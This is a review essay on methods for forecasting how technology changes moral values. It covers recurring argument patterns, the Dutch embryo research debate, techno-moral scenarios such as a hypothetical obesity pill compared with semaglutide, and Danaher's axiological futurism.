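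Justice gets only passing attention while a technology's effects are still speculative. Arguments about the good life often get no direct answer. The technology's promoters tend to treat them as private beliefs that people may hold but should not impose on others.

### How one argument provokes the next

A debate usually starts when promoters of a technology promise benefits. Critics question those benefits, and appeal to rights, justice and the good life when a discussion of costs and risks leaves out their concerns. Promoters then try to return the debate to consequences, which are easier to measure and manage.

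The dispute over nanoparticles roughly followed this course. A few people gave early warnings in the late 1990s. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on production, and the debate became so bitter that some promoters contested the critics' right to speak. After the reinsurer Swiss Re published a report in 2004 on the unknown risks, governments and scientists accepted those risks as a proper subject for research and regulation. The critics had won a hearing on risk, but whether anyone needed the products received less attention.

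An invented debate about a brain implant, based partly on Swierstra and Rip's examples, might go like this:

1. Developers announce a revolutionary implant that will let paralysed patients communicate.
2. Critics reply that nobody knows what such a new device will do to a brain over several decades.
3. The developers now stress precedent: people have handed part of their memory over to writing for thousands of years.
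4. Critics turn to rights, since a device that reads brain signals might expose private thoughts.
5. The developers treat this as a technical risk and promise encryption.
6. Other people ask whether life with a machine in the brain is a good life. The developers answer that each patient can decide.
7. Trials go well and the public approves. Critics have no strong objection to helping paralysed patients, so they warn that companies will later sell implants for pleasure, or that someone will use them to control minds.
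8. The developers reply that people will get used to new uses, as they did to IVF, and that competitors abroad will develop them anyway.

The corruption and habituation arguments come late because people tend to use them when neither side has won on the merits of the technology itself.

### Testing the inventory on tissue engineering

An inventory compiled from past debates will fit those debates, so it is fairer to test it on another one. Ethicists in EuroSTEC, a European project on engineering soft tissue for children with birth defects, compared the inventory with the published debate on tissue engineering, in which scientists grow replacement tissue from cells. They found that the debate was mainly among experts and that arguments from consequences were by far the most prominent. Many publications discussed rights and duties, on both sides. Some used arguments about the good life, and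 justice came up only sporadically. The ethicists found no arguments about how tissue engineering might change morality.

Most of this fits what Swierstra and Rip described, including the minor role of justice. The missing arguments are harder to interpret. They might be evidence against the inventory, but the debate might also not have reached that stage, or experts might avoid such arguments when writing for one another. The EuroSTEC ethicists saw their absence as a shortcoming of the debate and wanted people to raise them. That makes sense if the inventory is a guide to what people ought to discuss. But if missing arguments are always treated as a fault in the debate, they can't be used to test the inventory's predictions.

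As a forecast, the inventory of recurring arguments needs dates or conditions. Predicting only that somebody will make a slippery-slope argument is safe but not very informative. Swierstra came closer in 2013 by predicting that questions about the good life would become more prominent once non-toxic nano-devices were available. Someone could check this by recording when each kind of argument entered the debate and how often people used it.

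Research teams can still use the inventory to prepare replies in advance, and scenario writers use it to invent realistic debates. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) extends the approach to quantum technology, which, like nanotechnology, has a wide range of possible uses and attracts hype, hope and fear. The patterns change as people learn from earlier disputes. For instance, promoters of nanotechnology invited discussion of ethics unusually early because they had seen what happened to biotechnology.

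### The Dutch Embryo Act

Dutch legislators wrote something close to the habituation argument into law. The Embryo Act of 2002 allowed research on embryos left over from IVF but banned the creation of embryos for research. Swierstra and Rip note that the act provided for reassessing the ban after five years to see whether moral views had evolved.

The clause went further than that, because it largely settled that the ban would end and left the date open. *Voorstel van wet van de leden Paternotte en Hermans tot wijziging van de Embryowet*, a later bill to end the ban, quotes the original wording, under which the ban would lapse on a date set by royal decree and the government had to propose that decree within five years. Legislators had made the ban temporary because they expected scientific advances that it would hold back, and because opinion in neighbouring countries was shifting.

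The deadline was 1 September 2007. In 2006, official evaluators advised lifting the ban, but in *Evaluatie Embryowet* (2006), a letter to parliament from the health ministry (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport), the state secretary called the picture mixed. Clinical embryologists said that leftover embryos were enough for their work, much of the research was in its infancy, and many countries had stricter laws. With an election weeks away, the state secretary left the decision to the next cabinet.

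That cabinet kept the ban, and in 2008 a change in the law removed the deadline. Paternotte and Hermans recount that evaluators repeated their advice in 2012 and 2021. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, gave a negative opinion on a government bill to lift the ban, and the bill never came to a vote. The lower house passed the members' bill in December 2025, by 90 votes to 59. The Senate approved it on 10 November 2026 by 38 to 35, as Darroch (2026) reports in *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*.

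If these votes reflect moral opinion, those who expected habituation correctly predicted the direction of change but were off by 19 years. But it is doubtful that the votes show habituation. Dutch people could not get used to a practice that was illegal in their country, although they could get used to IVF and research on leftover embryos, and could watch Britain, where creating embryos for research has been legal since 1990. Elections and coalition agreements also determined when parliament could consider the question.

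The norm may also have changed without much change in the values behind it. Paternotte and Hermans argue that their bill preserves the Act's balance between protecting early human life and allowing medical research, and that the science has advanced since 2002. Those advances could have led someone to change sides without changing their values.

The best sign of a real shift in attitudes comes from the Christian Democrats. In 2007 their leader headed the cabinet that kept the ban, but in 2025 most of their members of parliament voted to end it. Their new leader said they had struggled with the decision and their supporters were divided, according to the official record of the vote, the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Afschaffing van het tijdelijk verbod op het doen ontstaan van embryo's* (2025). Public polling on the same question since 2002 would be better evidence.

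The inventory predicted the arguments much better. In the lower house, an opponent from the ChristenUnie, a Christian party, warned that the law opened a door and that nobody could see clearly what would come through it. The same speaker complained that much of the debate had been about technique when the law also raised a question of principle. Another opponent said the bill would usurp a power reserved for the Creator. On the other side, Paternotte and Hermans quoted the evaluators' warning that without careful safety research in a country like the Netherlands, others would introduce new fertility techniques by trial and error. Darroch reports that an opponent in the Senate did not want to "open the door to a sliding scale". After the vote, a guest on NPO Radio 1's *Kan je binnenkort je baby zelf samenstellen?* warned of designer babies.

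Supporters can see the years from 2002 to 2026 as a society slowly getting used to embryo research, while opponents can see a slippery slope from using leftover embryos to creating new ones. Swierstra and Rip compare such debates to an arena with winners and losers, but they offer no method for predicting who will win. If two Dutch senators had switched sides, the bill would have failed after much the same debate. To predict which side will win, a forecaster also needs to know how persuasive each side's arguments are, which later researchers tried to measure as "argument advantage".

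## Scenarios in which morality changes with the technology

The inventory of recurring arguments helps forecasters predict what people will say about a new technology. Forecasters also need a way to imagine how the dispute might end and what people will believe afterwards. In the late 2000s, Swierstra and two Dutch colleagues, Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding, developed techno-moral scenarios for this purpose. These are stories of the future in which technology and morality change each other.

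Planners had long used scenarios to prepare for several possible futures, without claiming that any was the most likely. According to 4TU.Ethics' *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, the outline of the research project behind the new method, ordinary scenarios had three faults. Their writers relied mainly on technologists, so moral questions came up haphazardly. The scenarios also described societies in which nobody argued, and treated moral beliefs as fixed, whatever the technology did. In *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* (2018), the social scientist Arnaldi gives the example of a story about drugs that improve thinking. The story might include one character who favours the drugs and one who opposes them, but neither would be likely to change their mind.

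### How to write a techno-moral scenario

*Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality* (Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding, 2010) sets out a three-step framework for writing these scenarios. The first step is to describe the technology and the current moral beliefs, practices and regulations that bear on it, often with some history. Boenink, for example, studied Dutch debates about breast cancer screening between 1960 and 2002. She then used the lessons in a scenario about nanotechnology in medicine, according to 4TU's profile *Marianne Boenink*.

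Next, the researchers imagine a controversy over the technology. They collect the promises people make for it, use the inventory to find likely objections, and work out how each side would answer the other. They review the published debate and may hold workshops with policymakers and technology assessors. They can also consider how developers might change the technology in response to criticism.

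In the last step, the researchers close the controversy by judging which resolution is most plausible. Developers might adapt the technology to existing morals, people might adapt their morals to the technology, or both might change. The researchers can repeat the last two steps to move the story further into the future, and can write more than one ending. Arnaldi notes that researchers have largely written the scenarios themselves, then shown them to the public or to interested groups to prompt discussion. The scenarios are often short stories about a particular person, because readers can more easily imagine a changed morality when they see it in someone's daily life.

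A scenario's ending contains the forecast of changed values, so it needs the most justification. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, a chapter in Sollie and Düwell's collection *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009), Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink argue that general principles, such as autonomy or avoiding harm, change slowly because they have proved useful in many settings. The interpretation of a principle within one practice, such as the rule that patients must give informed consent, changes faster. Answers to concrete questions, such as whether to ask a ten-year-old for consent, change fastest. An ending that fits the general principles is therefore more plausible than one that violates them.

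The other guide is what the technology makes feasible. People tend to dismiss a norm that is very hard to follow. A technology that makes the norm easier to follow can win it more support, and people may acquire a duty to do something that used to be impossible. A norm can also weaken when technology makes it harder to follow.

These guides leave scenario writers a lot of freedom. Swierstra and colleagues admit that belief in a natural hierarchy between men and women was also very old, yet it changed within decades, partly because of the contraceptive pill. Someone using the first guide in 1960 might well have ruled that change out. The principles also don't determine how a scenario ends when both sides appeal to the same one, as people often do with autonomy.

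The 2010 paper includes a scenario about biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on humans. Brey reports that it is set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030 and includes several changes in how people conduct these experiments. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, by Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink, describes a scenario in which testing for genetic susceptibility to common diseases becomes a private decision, which strengthens the norm of self-determination. Companies such as 23andMe were already selling genetic tests directly to consumers in 2007, so this scenario partly extended an existing trend.

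### The obesity pill

The 2009 scenario is about a pill that lets people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. Swierstra and colleagues started with two competing views of obesity in the Netherlands. According to one, obesity is a sign of weak will, and each person has a duty to maintain a healthy weight. According to the other, popular among policymakers and scientists, people's surroundings largely determine how they live, so the state should make those surroundings healthier.

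In the scenario, the pill's promoters promise to cure obesity and save society the cost of treating its effects. They expect the price to fall until nearly everyone can afford the pill, which would close the gap in obesity between rich and poor. They also argue that nobody has grounds to deny others the right to take it.

Both existing camps object to the pill. Those who believe in willpower complain that people can now buy a healthy body instead of earning it. They argue that the pill replaces dependence on the body with dependence on medical technology, so those who take it gain no autonomy. Those who want healthier surroundings point out that poorer people, who are most affected by obesity, may be unable to afford the pill. They also fear that governments will neglect the social causes of obesity once the rich can protect themselves.

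The promoters answer each camp in its own terms. They tell the believers in willpower that self-control was only the best method available before the pill. They tell those who favour changing people's surroundings that wealthy volunteers could test the pill first and that, if it works for them, justice will require making it available to everyone.

Doctors first prescribe the obesity pill to a small group of patients for whom other treatments have failed. But there is no sharp medical boundary between these patients and people with bad habits. It is rational for obese people to seek a diagnosis, since others condemn them as weak-willed. Some press their doctors for a prescription, and others get the pill through the internet. People increasingly see obesity as a disease instead of a sin. Many come to see exercise as a waste of time and lose patience with policies that try to change how everyone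 lives. They enjoy eating without guilt, which Swierstra and colleagues call "the liberation of fun". A minority still disagrees, and some of its members may attach more importance to having a "natural" weight.

In this story, people keep the general principles but reinterpret them to favour the pill. Self-control becomes much less important and pleasure somewhat more so. The story is closer to a value forecast than anything an ethicist could produce with a fixed checklist, because it specifies which values change and in which direction. But Swierstra and colleagues gave it no date or probability and stressed that other endings were also plausible.

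### Comparing the scenario with real weight-loss drugs

A rough comparison with events became possible in 2021, when regulators began approving a new generation of weight-loss drugs, starting with semaglutide. People first took these drugs for weight loss as weekly injections, and later also as pills. In a major trial, participants who took semaglutide lost about 15 per cent of their body weight on average.

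Much of the imagined debate took place. Critics called the drugs an easy way out, people argued about who should pay for them, and some public health experts worried that they would distract governments from unhealthy food. People without a medical need also bought them online, much as in the scenario. Swierstra and colleagues did not foresee that demand for weight loss would contribute to shortages for people with diabetes, who use the same drug.

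The forecast that people would come to see obesity as a disease is harder to assess. The American Medical Association had already classified it as one in 2013, so the new drugs cannot explain that decision. The drugs may have spread this view among the public, but many users still face disapproval for taking a drug instead of relying on willpower.

The liberation of fun has not happened, partly because the real drugs work differently. The imagined pill lets people eat all they want without consequences, whereas semaglutide makes them want less. Doctors also advise users to eat well and exercise. Governments still try to change people's surroundings too. New restrictions on advertising unhealthy food took effect in Britain in January 2026, when many people there were already using the drugs.

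Attitudes may still change, since a few years is a short time for values to shift. But the comparison suggests that scenario writers can predict the arguments quite well and still get the resulting values wrong. The arguments about fairness and willpower apply to almost any effective weight-loss drug, but the forecast that people would eat without restraint depended on how the drug worked, which Swierstra and colleagues had deliberately left open.

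### Testing the promises behind a scenario

Scenario writers can reduce such errors by examining the promises they start from. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) responded to critics who wanted ethicists to speculate less and check the technical facts more. They agreed that ethicists should not simply believe developers, but argued that ethicists should test all three claims in a typical promise: that the technology is feasible, that people will use it as intended, and that the result is desirable.

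Since nobody can yet know whether claims about the future are true, Lucivero and colleagues assess whether they are plausible, meaning that a particular audience finds them convincing. An audience may be convinced because it knows too little, so the ethicist brings in historical examples and people with other expertise.

Their main example is a "fertility chip" that the University of Twente publicised in 2010. A man would test his semen at home, and the chip would count the sperm by detecting a brief change in electrical resistance as each one passed an electrode. The device would show him only that the test had worked, and his gynaecologist would give him the result. The university expected the chip to make testing less awkward and the diagnosis more reliable, and its researchers thought it could reduce costs.

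To test feasibility, an ethicist asks who is making the claim, for what audience, and whether they are seeking money or support. The ethicist then visits the laboratory, where researchers discuss doubts they leave out of public announcements. The developers of the sperm-testing chip did not think it was accurate enough to replace decisive laboratory tests, or that a single measurement would be enough. They also still had to find out whether a similar device could measure how well sperm moved and whether their shape was normal.

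The ethicist tests usability by going through the expected use step by step, asking how a man gets the chip, how often he must repeat the test, and what the gynaecologist does when he brings the device in. Doctors, nurses, patients and other people who know the existing practice can then point out obstacles, or uses that the developers had not considered. For example, cattle traders might want to use the chip to check a bull's fertility before a sale.

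To test desirability, the ethicist first asks what the promised benefits mean to different people. A home sperm test may give a man more privacy, but he may not find it convenient if he has to test himself repeatedly for a month and then wait for a doctor's verdict. Some patients might want to avoid the gynaecologist altogether, while doctors might insist that judging the result is their responsibility. The ethicist also uses the inventory of arguments and past cases of technomoral change to consider how the device could alter what people value. The developers assumed that a doctor would announce the results, but companies have since sold home sperm tests that give users the results directly.

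Lucivero and colleagues conclude that promises about new technologies often overstate what the engineering will achieve and understate how much morality might change. An ethicist therefore needs to question whether the device will work as promised and imagine how values might change with it.

For the obesity pill, the feasibility test would have required asking pharmacologists how a weight-loss drug was likely to work. Appetite suppressants already existed in 2009, so their answer might have changed the scenario's ending. Claims about values are harder to test because the people judging them have present-day morals. A Dutch panel in 1960 would probably have found the sexual morality of 1990 implausible, even if it had included many kinds of expert.

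A plausible scenario can be improbable. If a scenario depends on five developments, each with a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true. Writing several scenarios helps, but policymakers still need probabilities to decide which one to prepare for.

### Who is responsible when morality changes

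Scenario writers also have to decide whom people will hold responsible for a technology's effects. In the obesity scenario, for instance, people could hold users responsible for their own weight, or the manufacturer responsible for side effects. Arnaldi thinks the original method left such arrangements largely implicit, and revised it to compare four "regimes of responsibility". The revised method also lets members of the public create scenarios in a workshop, instead of only discussing finished ones.

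The participants begin by inventing a character. In Arnaldi's trial story, written with students in Padua in 2017, the character is Frans, a 45-year-old Dutch financial analyst with children and a mortgage. His employer wants him to have a brain implant that will download training and keep him attentive all day. If he doesn't get one, a computer will replace him.

The participants then describe the technology, the relevant morals and the social setting, including whether people are mainly competing or cooperating. Next, they set out the promises and objections. Frans is told that his productivity and salary will rise, but he worries about damage to his brain and about whether he can afford a reliable implant. He also wonders what pleasure there would be in learning without effort. Finally, the participants write a version of the story for each regime.

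| Regime | How it assigns responsibility | What it could mean for the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Those who caused harm face punishment | Manufacturers pay fines, and employees sue employers who overwork them |
| Risk | Victims receive compensation, whoever was at fault | Manufacturers' insurance pays for malfunctions |
| Safety | People hold back when serious harm is possible but uncertain | Regulators delay use at work until long-term studies are complete |
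| Responsible research and innovation | Developers, users and others share the task of steering the technology | Employees help decide what the implant should do, or whether to develop it |

The examples for fault and risk come from Arnaldi's story, and the other two examples extend it. Because real societies mix these regimes, the participants finish by combining compatible parts into one or more "meta-scenarios". For example, compensation and punishment can coexist, but a policy on doping in sport could not easily rely on both voluntary compliance and sanctions.

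The revision makes scenarios more useful to lawmakers, who can change rules on liability and insurance more easily than they can change values. But in the fault, risk and combined versions, Frans suppresses his doubts and takes the implant because he needs his job. The rules affect who pays if something goes wrong, but they don't remove the pressure to accept the implant. Someone who wanted to know whether workers would come to see implants as normal would learn more by varying that pressure, for example by giving Frans a strong trade union or an employer who could not dismiss him for refusing.

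### Does a scenario have to be right?

Brey objects that techno-moral scenarios predict public debates, which may not be about the issues that deserve attention. A scenario's ending raises the same problem, since the resolution people are most likely to accept may not be the one they ought to accept.

Swierstra and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they do not want people to accept the morality of the future just because it is coming. But they think later generations might have learned something. They write scenarios to widen readers' moral imagination, so that readers can compare today's morality with the future one and question their own assumptions.

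Swierstra and colleagues also argue that people today have an advantage over their future selves, because people today can still consider alternatives and do not yet have the biases of the society they are judging. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing the rules of a just society without knowing one's own place in it.

This is a good reply if readers use a scenario to reflect on ethics. Someone who reads about the obesity pill might ask why self-control is admirable, and whether it would still be admirable if nobody needed it. Those questions are worth asking even if the story never comes true. Ethicists could also use a scenario to find values that a checklist omits, then judge for themselves which concerns are justified.

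The reply works less well for policymakers who want advance warning. In its project outline, 4TU.Ethics hoped that researchers could "plausibly predict future moral controversies", and Swierstra and colleagues give Europe's unexpected distrust of genetically modified crops as a reason to explore moral change in advance. A government preparing for such a controversy needs to know how likely it is. Different people will imagine different futures from the same starting point. Swierstra and colleagues consider this an asset, but for a forecaster it is evidence that the method does not determine the answer.

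The claim that scenarios widen the imagination is testable too. Researchers could randomly give some policymakers a techno-moral scenario and others an ordinary briefing on the same technology. They could ask both groups why a thoughtful person in 2050 might disagree with them, and compare the range of reasons each group gave. To find out whether the scenario also affected decisions, the researchers would have to track which research each group next chose to fund or which rules it adopted.

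## Axiological futurism: mapping the values people could come to hold

A techno-moral scenario follows one path from today's morality to a possible later one. In 2021 Danaher proposed studying the whole range of paths. Others had already imagined future values, including researchers in the 1960s who forecast American values and writers who expected a society without privacy. But Danaher thought they had mostly focused on a single technology or a favourite theory, and wanted a systematic search.

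Danaher uses the term "axiological possibility space" for the set of all axiologies that people or their successors could hold. Axiological futurism is the study of that space and of how civilisations might move through it. Researchers can do this descriptively, by asking how values could change or are likely to, or normatively, by asking how they should. Danaher finds normative reasoning of this kind in American constitutional law, where some judges have decided cases partly out of a wish to be on the right side of history.

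### What an axiology contains and how it changes

In Danaher's account, an axiology covers what is good or bad, whose good counts and what ranks above what. Its fourth element is the attitude people should take to what they value, such as maximising it or protecting it. Two people who agree that wilderness is good may still disagree about how to respond to it. One would clear a small forest to save a larger one, while the other would refuse to clear any.

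An axiology doesn't include rules about right and wrong action, but Danaher argues that beliefs about what is good, and for whom, largely shape these rules. For example, someone who doesn't think animals can be harmed will see no direct moral question in how people treat them. Kantian philosophers may instead derive what is valuable from rules that a rational agent must accept, and Danaher leaves that dispute open.

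An axiology can change in three ways. People can add or remove goods and bads, change how they rank them, or widen or narrow the circle of beings who count. Danaher reads the rise of fascism as a narrowing of this circle. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) adds a fourth way, a change in the favoured pattern of outcomes, for instance from wanting the largest total of some good to wanting everyone to have enough of it.

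The causes of value change are either intellectual or material. Intellectual causes include noticing a contradiction in one's own beliefs, following an argument to its conclusion, and admiring someone who lives differently. Material causes are changes in the conditions of life. Danaher thinks it is probably not a coincidence that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, since machines removed some of the need for slave labour.

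Changes in values usually have both technological and non-technological causes. Danaher told Vilaça and Karasinski (2023), in *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism*, that contraception could not have changed sexual morality in Ireland while the law banned its sale. The wider acceptance of same-sex relationships, one of the largest recent changes in Western morality, seems to him to have had no technological cause, so a forecaster who watched only technology would have missed it.

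### Three families of methods

Danaher's first family of methods maps the logical space of a value by finding the dimensions along which people's ideas of it differ. The political philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini did this for freedom. Theories of freedom are about interference, and they differ on whether a person is made unfree only by actual interference or also by possible interference, and on whether all interference counts or only unjustified interference. Combining these options gives four ideas of freedom.

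Imagine a car that its manufacturer can switch off remotely. The four ideas give different conditions under which the driver is unfree:

| | Only actual interference counts | Possible interference counts too |
|---|---|---|
| **Only unjustified interference counts** | The company switches off the car without good reason | The company could switch off the car without good reason |
| **All interference counts** | The company switches off the car, even for a good reason | The company is able to switch off the car at all |

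The table helps a forecaster because people could move from one cell to another while still telling pollsters that they value freedom. If most drivers object to the switch at first and later mind only when a company uses it, their idea of freedom has moved from the right-hand column to the left. The table shows that such a shift is possible, but not how likely it is.

Maps that cover several values quickly become unmanageable. If a society can rate each of ten values high or low, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and there are more than 3.6 million ways to rank the ten. Danaher mentions work by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who derives morality from seven types of cooperation and arrives at just over 2,000 possible moral systems, before counting the ways of combining them. Some combinations can be ruled out. For example, mathematicians have shown that certain definitions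 of fairness cannot normally all be satisfied at once. Psychology may rule out others, if human morality rests on a handful of basic concerns, as some psychologists believe.

The second family of methods is meant to uncover causes. Nobody can run an experiment on a whole civilisation, so Danaher recommends three substitutes. Historians can study how values changed alongside technology and ideas. Anthropologists can compare societies that have adopted a technology to different degrees, such as Japan, where robots are more widely used and accepted than in most Western countries. They can also compare communities within a country. Poorer communities often live under more algorithmic surveillance than rich ones, and may show how attitudes will change as surveillance spreads. Psychologists can run experiments such as the Moral Machine, in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car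 should spare in an unavoidable crash, though even that experiment covered only one technology and one kind of dilemma.

The third family consists of ways to organise group work, which is useful because a single author tends to pursue one or two changes and ignore the rest. Group members first generate ideas separately, then criticise and develop one another's ideas, and then agree on a product. Danaher and colleagues had earlier used this procedure to write a research agenda on government by algorithm. Danaher suggests that groups could also hold mock constitutional conventions, at which they draft and debate the values of future societies.

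TSElosophers, a reading group in Turku, Finland, supported the project in *Futures of Values* (2022) but doubted that Danaher had described the methods in enough detail for anyone to carry it out. The complaint is fair because, although the procedure for mapping a single value is clear, Danaher gives no rule for combining the evidence on causes. A researcher whose historical and experimental evidence conflicted would not know which to follow.

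### Morris on energy and values

To show how axiological futurism might work in practice, Danaher adapted a theory by the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris argues that the way a society captures energy determines which values help it succeed.

Foragers get their energy by hunting and gathering. Morris estimates that they captured 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories per person per day, including energy they did not eat, according to a review quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Because they moved around, they could not accumulate much, and anyone mistreated by a would-be chief could leave. Their food supply was precarious, so it made sense to share. They valued equality but tolerated a good deal of violence. Morris thinks at least 10 per cent of adults died violently.

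Farmers captured much more energy than foragers but had to stay in one place, divide up the work and coordinate it. Their societies came to regard inequality of wealth and power as right. Families that passed land down the generations put a high value on women's sexual purity. Farming could not survive constant feuding, so tolerance of private violence fell. Fossil fuels then made large, mobile, specialised societies possible. People in these societies tend to reject political and gender hierarchy and are very intolerant of violence, though they accept more inequality of wealth than foragers did.

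Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, quotes Morris as saying that "each age gets the thought it needs". This happens through selection, as communities whose values suit their source of energy survive and prosper, and others copy them or disappear.

The main criticism of Morris is that he misidentifies what causes values to change. In *Fueling Value Change*, Ranalli (2016) argues that energy affects values only through the way a society is organised. Athens and Venice held some modern values long before fossil fuels. Morris attributes this to the extra energy they obtained through trade, but he does not show how importing spices, for example, could have made Venetians more egalitarian. Ranalli's simpler explanation is that a trading city rewards initiative, lets people rise, and needs laws that apply to everyone.

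Ranalli also complains that Morris leaves out pastoralists, whose warriors became the ruling class in many farming societies. As a result, those societies often had two sets of values, and the rulers valued hierarchy and violence much more than the farmers did. Morris also considers slavery necessary to farming societies, but not all of them practised it. Selection can explain why a value spreads, but not where it came from. Ranalli suspects that the desires to dominate and to resist domination are both part of human nature, and so will recur under any energy system.

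Pitetti reports a different objection from the classicist Richard Seaford, who thought Morris had mistaken competition and efficiency, which modern capitalism prizes, for the forces behind all cultural change. Morris rejected the charge.

Morris uses his theory to forecast a "post-human" society if energy use keeps growing exponentially, and a return to older values if it collapses. Ranalli points out that energy use could also level off, or fall and then recover, as nuclear and renewable power replace fossil fuels. If a country came to get nearly all its energy from renewables and its people remained as attached to democracy and equality as before, that would count against a theory that explains values by the source of energy, but not against one that explains them by the amount of energy or by social organisation.

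### The triangle of three intelligences

Danaher goes a step further back than Morris. People capture energy by solving problems, so perhaps the kind of intelligence a society relies on shapes its values more than its fuel does. By intelligence Danaher means the ability to solve problems in different environments. It can belong to individuals, to groups working together, or to machines. Each kind has a matching "ideal type", a deliberately simplified society that relies on that kind alone:

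| Corner of the triangle | Technologies that strengthen it | Who matters most | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Tools, drugs or implants that enhance a person | The capable individual | Responsibility, agency, self-determination, moral equality |
| Collective intelligence | Communication networks | The group | Solidarity, cohesion, common ownership, the common good |
| Artificial intelligence | AI and robots | Humans, as beneficiaries of what machines do | Leisure, play, idleness, abundance |

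No real society sits at a corner of the triangle. Danaher thinks that for most of history societies moved along the edge between the individual and the group, and that AI has now made the rest of the triangle possible. Near the AI corner, machines would do the important thinking and people would enjoy the results, as in the film *WALL-E* or Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Danaher admits that a society fully devoted to AI might treat the machines as the beings who matter most, but considers this less feasible in the near future.

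The model implies that if a society hands more of its problem-solving to machines, its people will come to rank leisure and abundance higher, and self-reliance and group loyalty lower. It does not predict whether any particular society will do this, or how quickly its values would change. It is also of little use for understanding disputes over race, gender or the treatment of animals. Danaher concedes that the model is too simple, relies on one technological cause and seems to overlook current moral conflicts over identity.

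The model is also hard to test because Danaher gives no way to measure where a society is in the triangle. In the interview, he placed China slightly closer to the AI corner, because its government uses AI for social control with few restrictions, and the European Union closer to the individual corner, because it puts privacy and human control first. But the values at the AI corner are leisure and abundance, and neither was a reason for these placements. A state that uses cameras to keep order could just as well belong near the collective corner. If researchers can choose a society's position after looking at its values, they can make the model fit any society.

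A testable version would need a separate measure of reliance on AI, such as the share of working hours that AI has replaced. Researchers could then predict that between now and 2045, the importance people attach to leisure relative to work will rise most in the countries where that share grows fastest. They would also need to control for income, since richer people may value leisure more regardless of AI.

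Danaher might not defend the model against these objections, having expressed doubt to Vilaça and Karasinski that it was correct and said that it rested purely on an analogy with Morris. The model improves on Morris's in one respect, because its contrast between individual and collective intelligence is partly about how people organise themselves, which Ranalli thought Morris should have examined. However, the TSElosophers worried that this contrast is itself Western.

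### Restricting the map to realistic possibilities

Danaher acknowledges that most of axiological possibility space is of no interest, such as a society that recognises no good except the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Excluding such cases requires deciding what "possible" means. A post on a University of Turku blog, *Future of Values. Some reflections* (2021), distinguishes what is logically possible, what would form a systematic theory, and what people could adopt given the limits of human life. Its author thinks all three readings are useful, the widest for stretching the imagination and the narrowest for estimating where values might actually go.

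Hopster wants researchers to concentrate on "realistic possibilities". A real possibility, in Hopster's terms, is anything that could still develop out of the state of the world at a given moment. Nobody knows exactly what those are, so a realistic possibility is one that people judge to be real on the best evidence they have. It must meet two criteria:

1. It is compatible with everything people already know.
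2. There is positive evidence for it, such as a well-understood mechanism that could bring it about or a precedent in history.

The knee-scratching society meets the first criterion, since no known fact strictly rules it out, but fails the second. A society that no longer cares who can see its members' personal data probably meets both. People could plausibly get used to exposure, and the meaning of privacy has already shifted from physical seclusion towards control of information.

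Danaher hoped to limit the space of possible values by using philosophers' existing lists of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. Hopster considers those lists too static. Sustainability, for example, became a widely held value only in the late twentieth century and does not reduce to any of the goods on them. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives the more recent example of explainability, which people began to treat as a value because machine-learning systems were so opaque.

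Hopster suggests that researchers study how things gain and lose moral significance. In England, for example, birth outside marriage was a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century but hardly counts as one now. Moral norms often arise in response to problems of living together, so a forecaster can start from the problems societies will probably face in the coming decades. Hopster also calls for a better account of what keeps values stable and for research on early signs of change. Nobody yet knows, for instance, whether growing disagreement about a value reliably shows that it is about to change.

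The second criterion may exclude too much. A forecaster in 1900 would have found little precedent for sustainability as a popular value, and would have had to foresee the environmental damage that later prompted it. New values are the hardest to support with evidence in advance, and Hopster criticises Danaher's lists for omitting them.

Even a restricted map may contain more possibilities than anyone can prepare for. Hopster borrows from climate science, where some researchers think policymakers need more than estimates of likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had rated a collapse of the Atlantic current system this century as very unlikely, but it is realistic and would do enormous harm, so governments have reason to plan for it. Hopster similarly advises engineers to start with the value changes that would make their design harmful, check which of those are realistic,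 and keep the design adaptable. A company making home cameras might ask what would happen if customers came to see constant recording as an insult.

This is sensible advice for a designer, who can follow it without estimating a probability. But realistic possibilities, like the plausible futures of TechEthos, are hard to check individually.

A map as a whole can be tested, though. Suppose a group publishes a list of realistic value changes now, and in 20 years other researchers identify the ten largest changes that surveys have recorded. Finding eight of them on the list would be unimpressive if the list included both a rise and a fall in every value. The researchers would have to score the list on what it excluded as well as what it included, and compare it with lists made without the method. Neither Danaher nor Hopster provides such a list.

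### Whose values are on the map?

Describing a civilisation as having a place in axiological space suggests that everyone in it has the same values. The TSElosophers objected to this, and Ranalli's farmers and warriors are a historical counterexample. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, proposes redefining the field so that researchers focus on disagreements and compare axiologies.

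A forecast of average opinion can miss a large change in values. Everyone in a country could be lukewarm about letting AI systems make medical decisions, rating it 5 out of 10. If half the population rated it 1 and the other half 9 twenty years later, the average would still be 5. A forecaster who predicted no change in the average would get a perfect score, although the country had gone from indifference to deep division. A forecast of the spread of opinion would have revealed the split. Comparing the two halves' axiologies would also show what they disagree about, such as how to rank values they share, or a value that only one half recognises.

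### Should expected moral revolutions guide people now?

If later generations will probably reject some of today's morality, people may wonder whether to change it now. Danaher and Hopster identify eight responses to this prospect in the philosophical literature, without defending any of them as correct (*The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, 2022). Some concern what people should do, and others what they should believe. The responses depend on assumptions about ethics and on how certain people are about the coming change.

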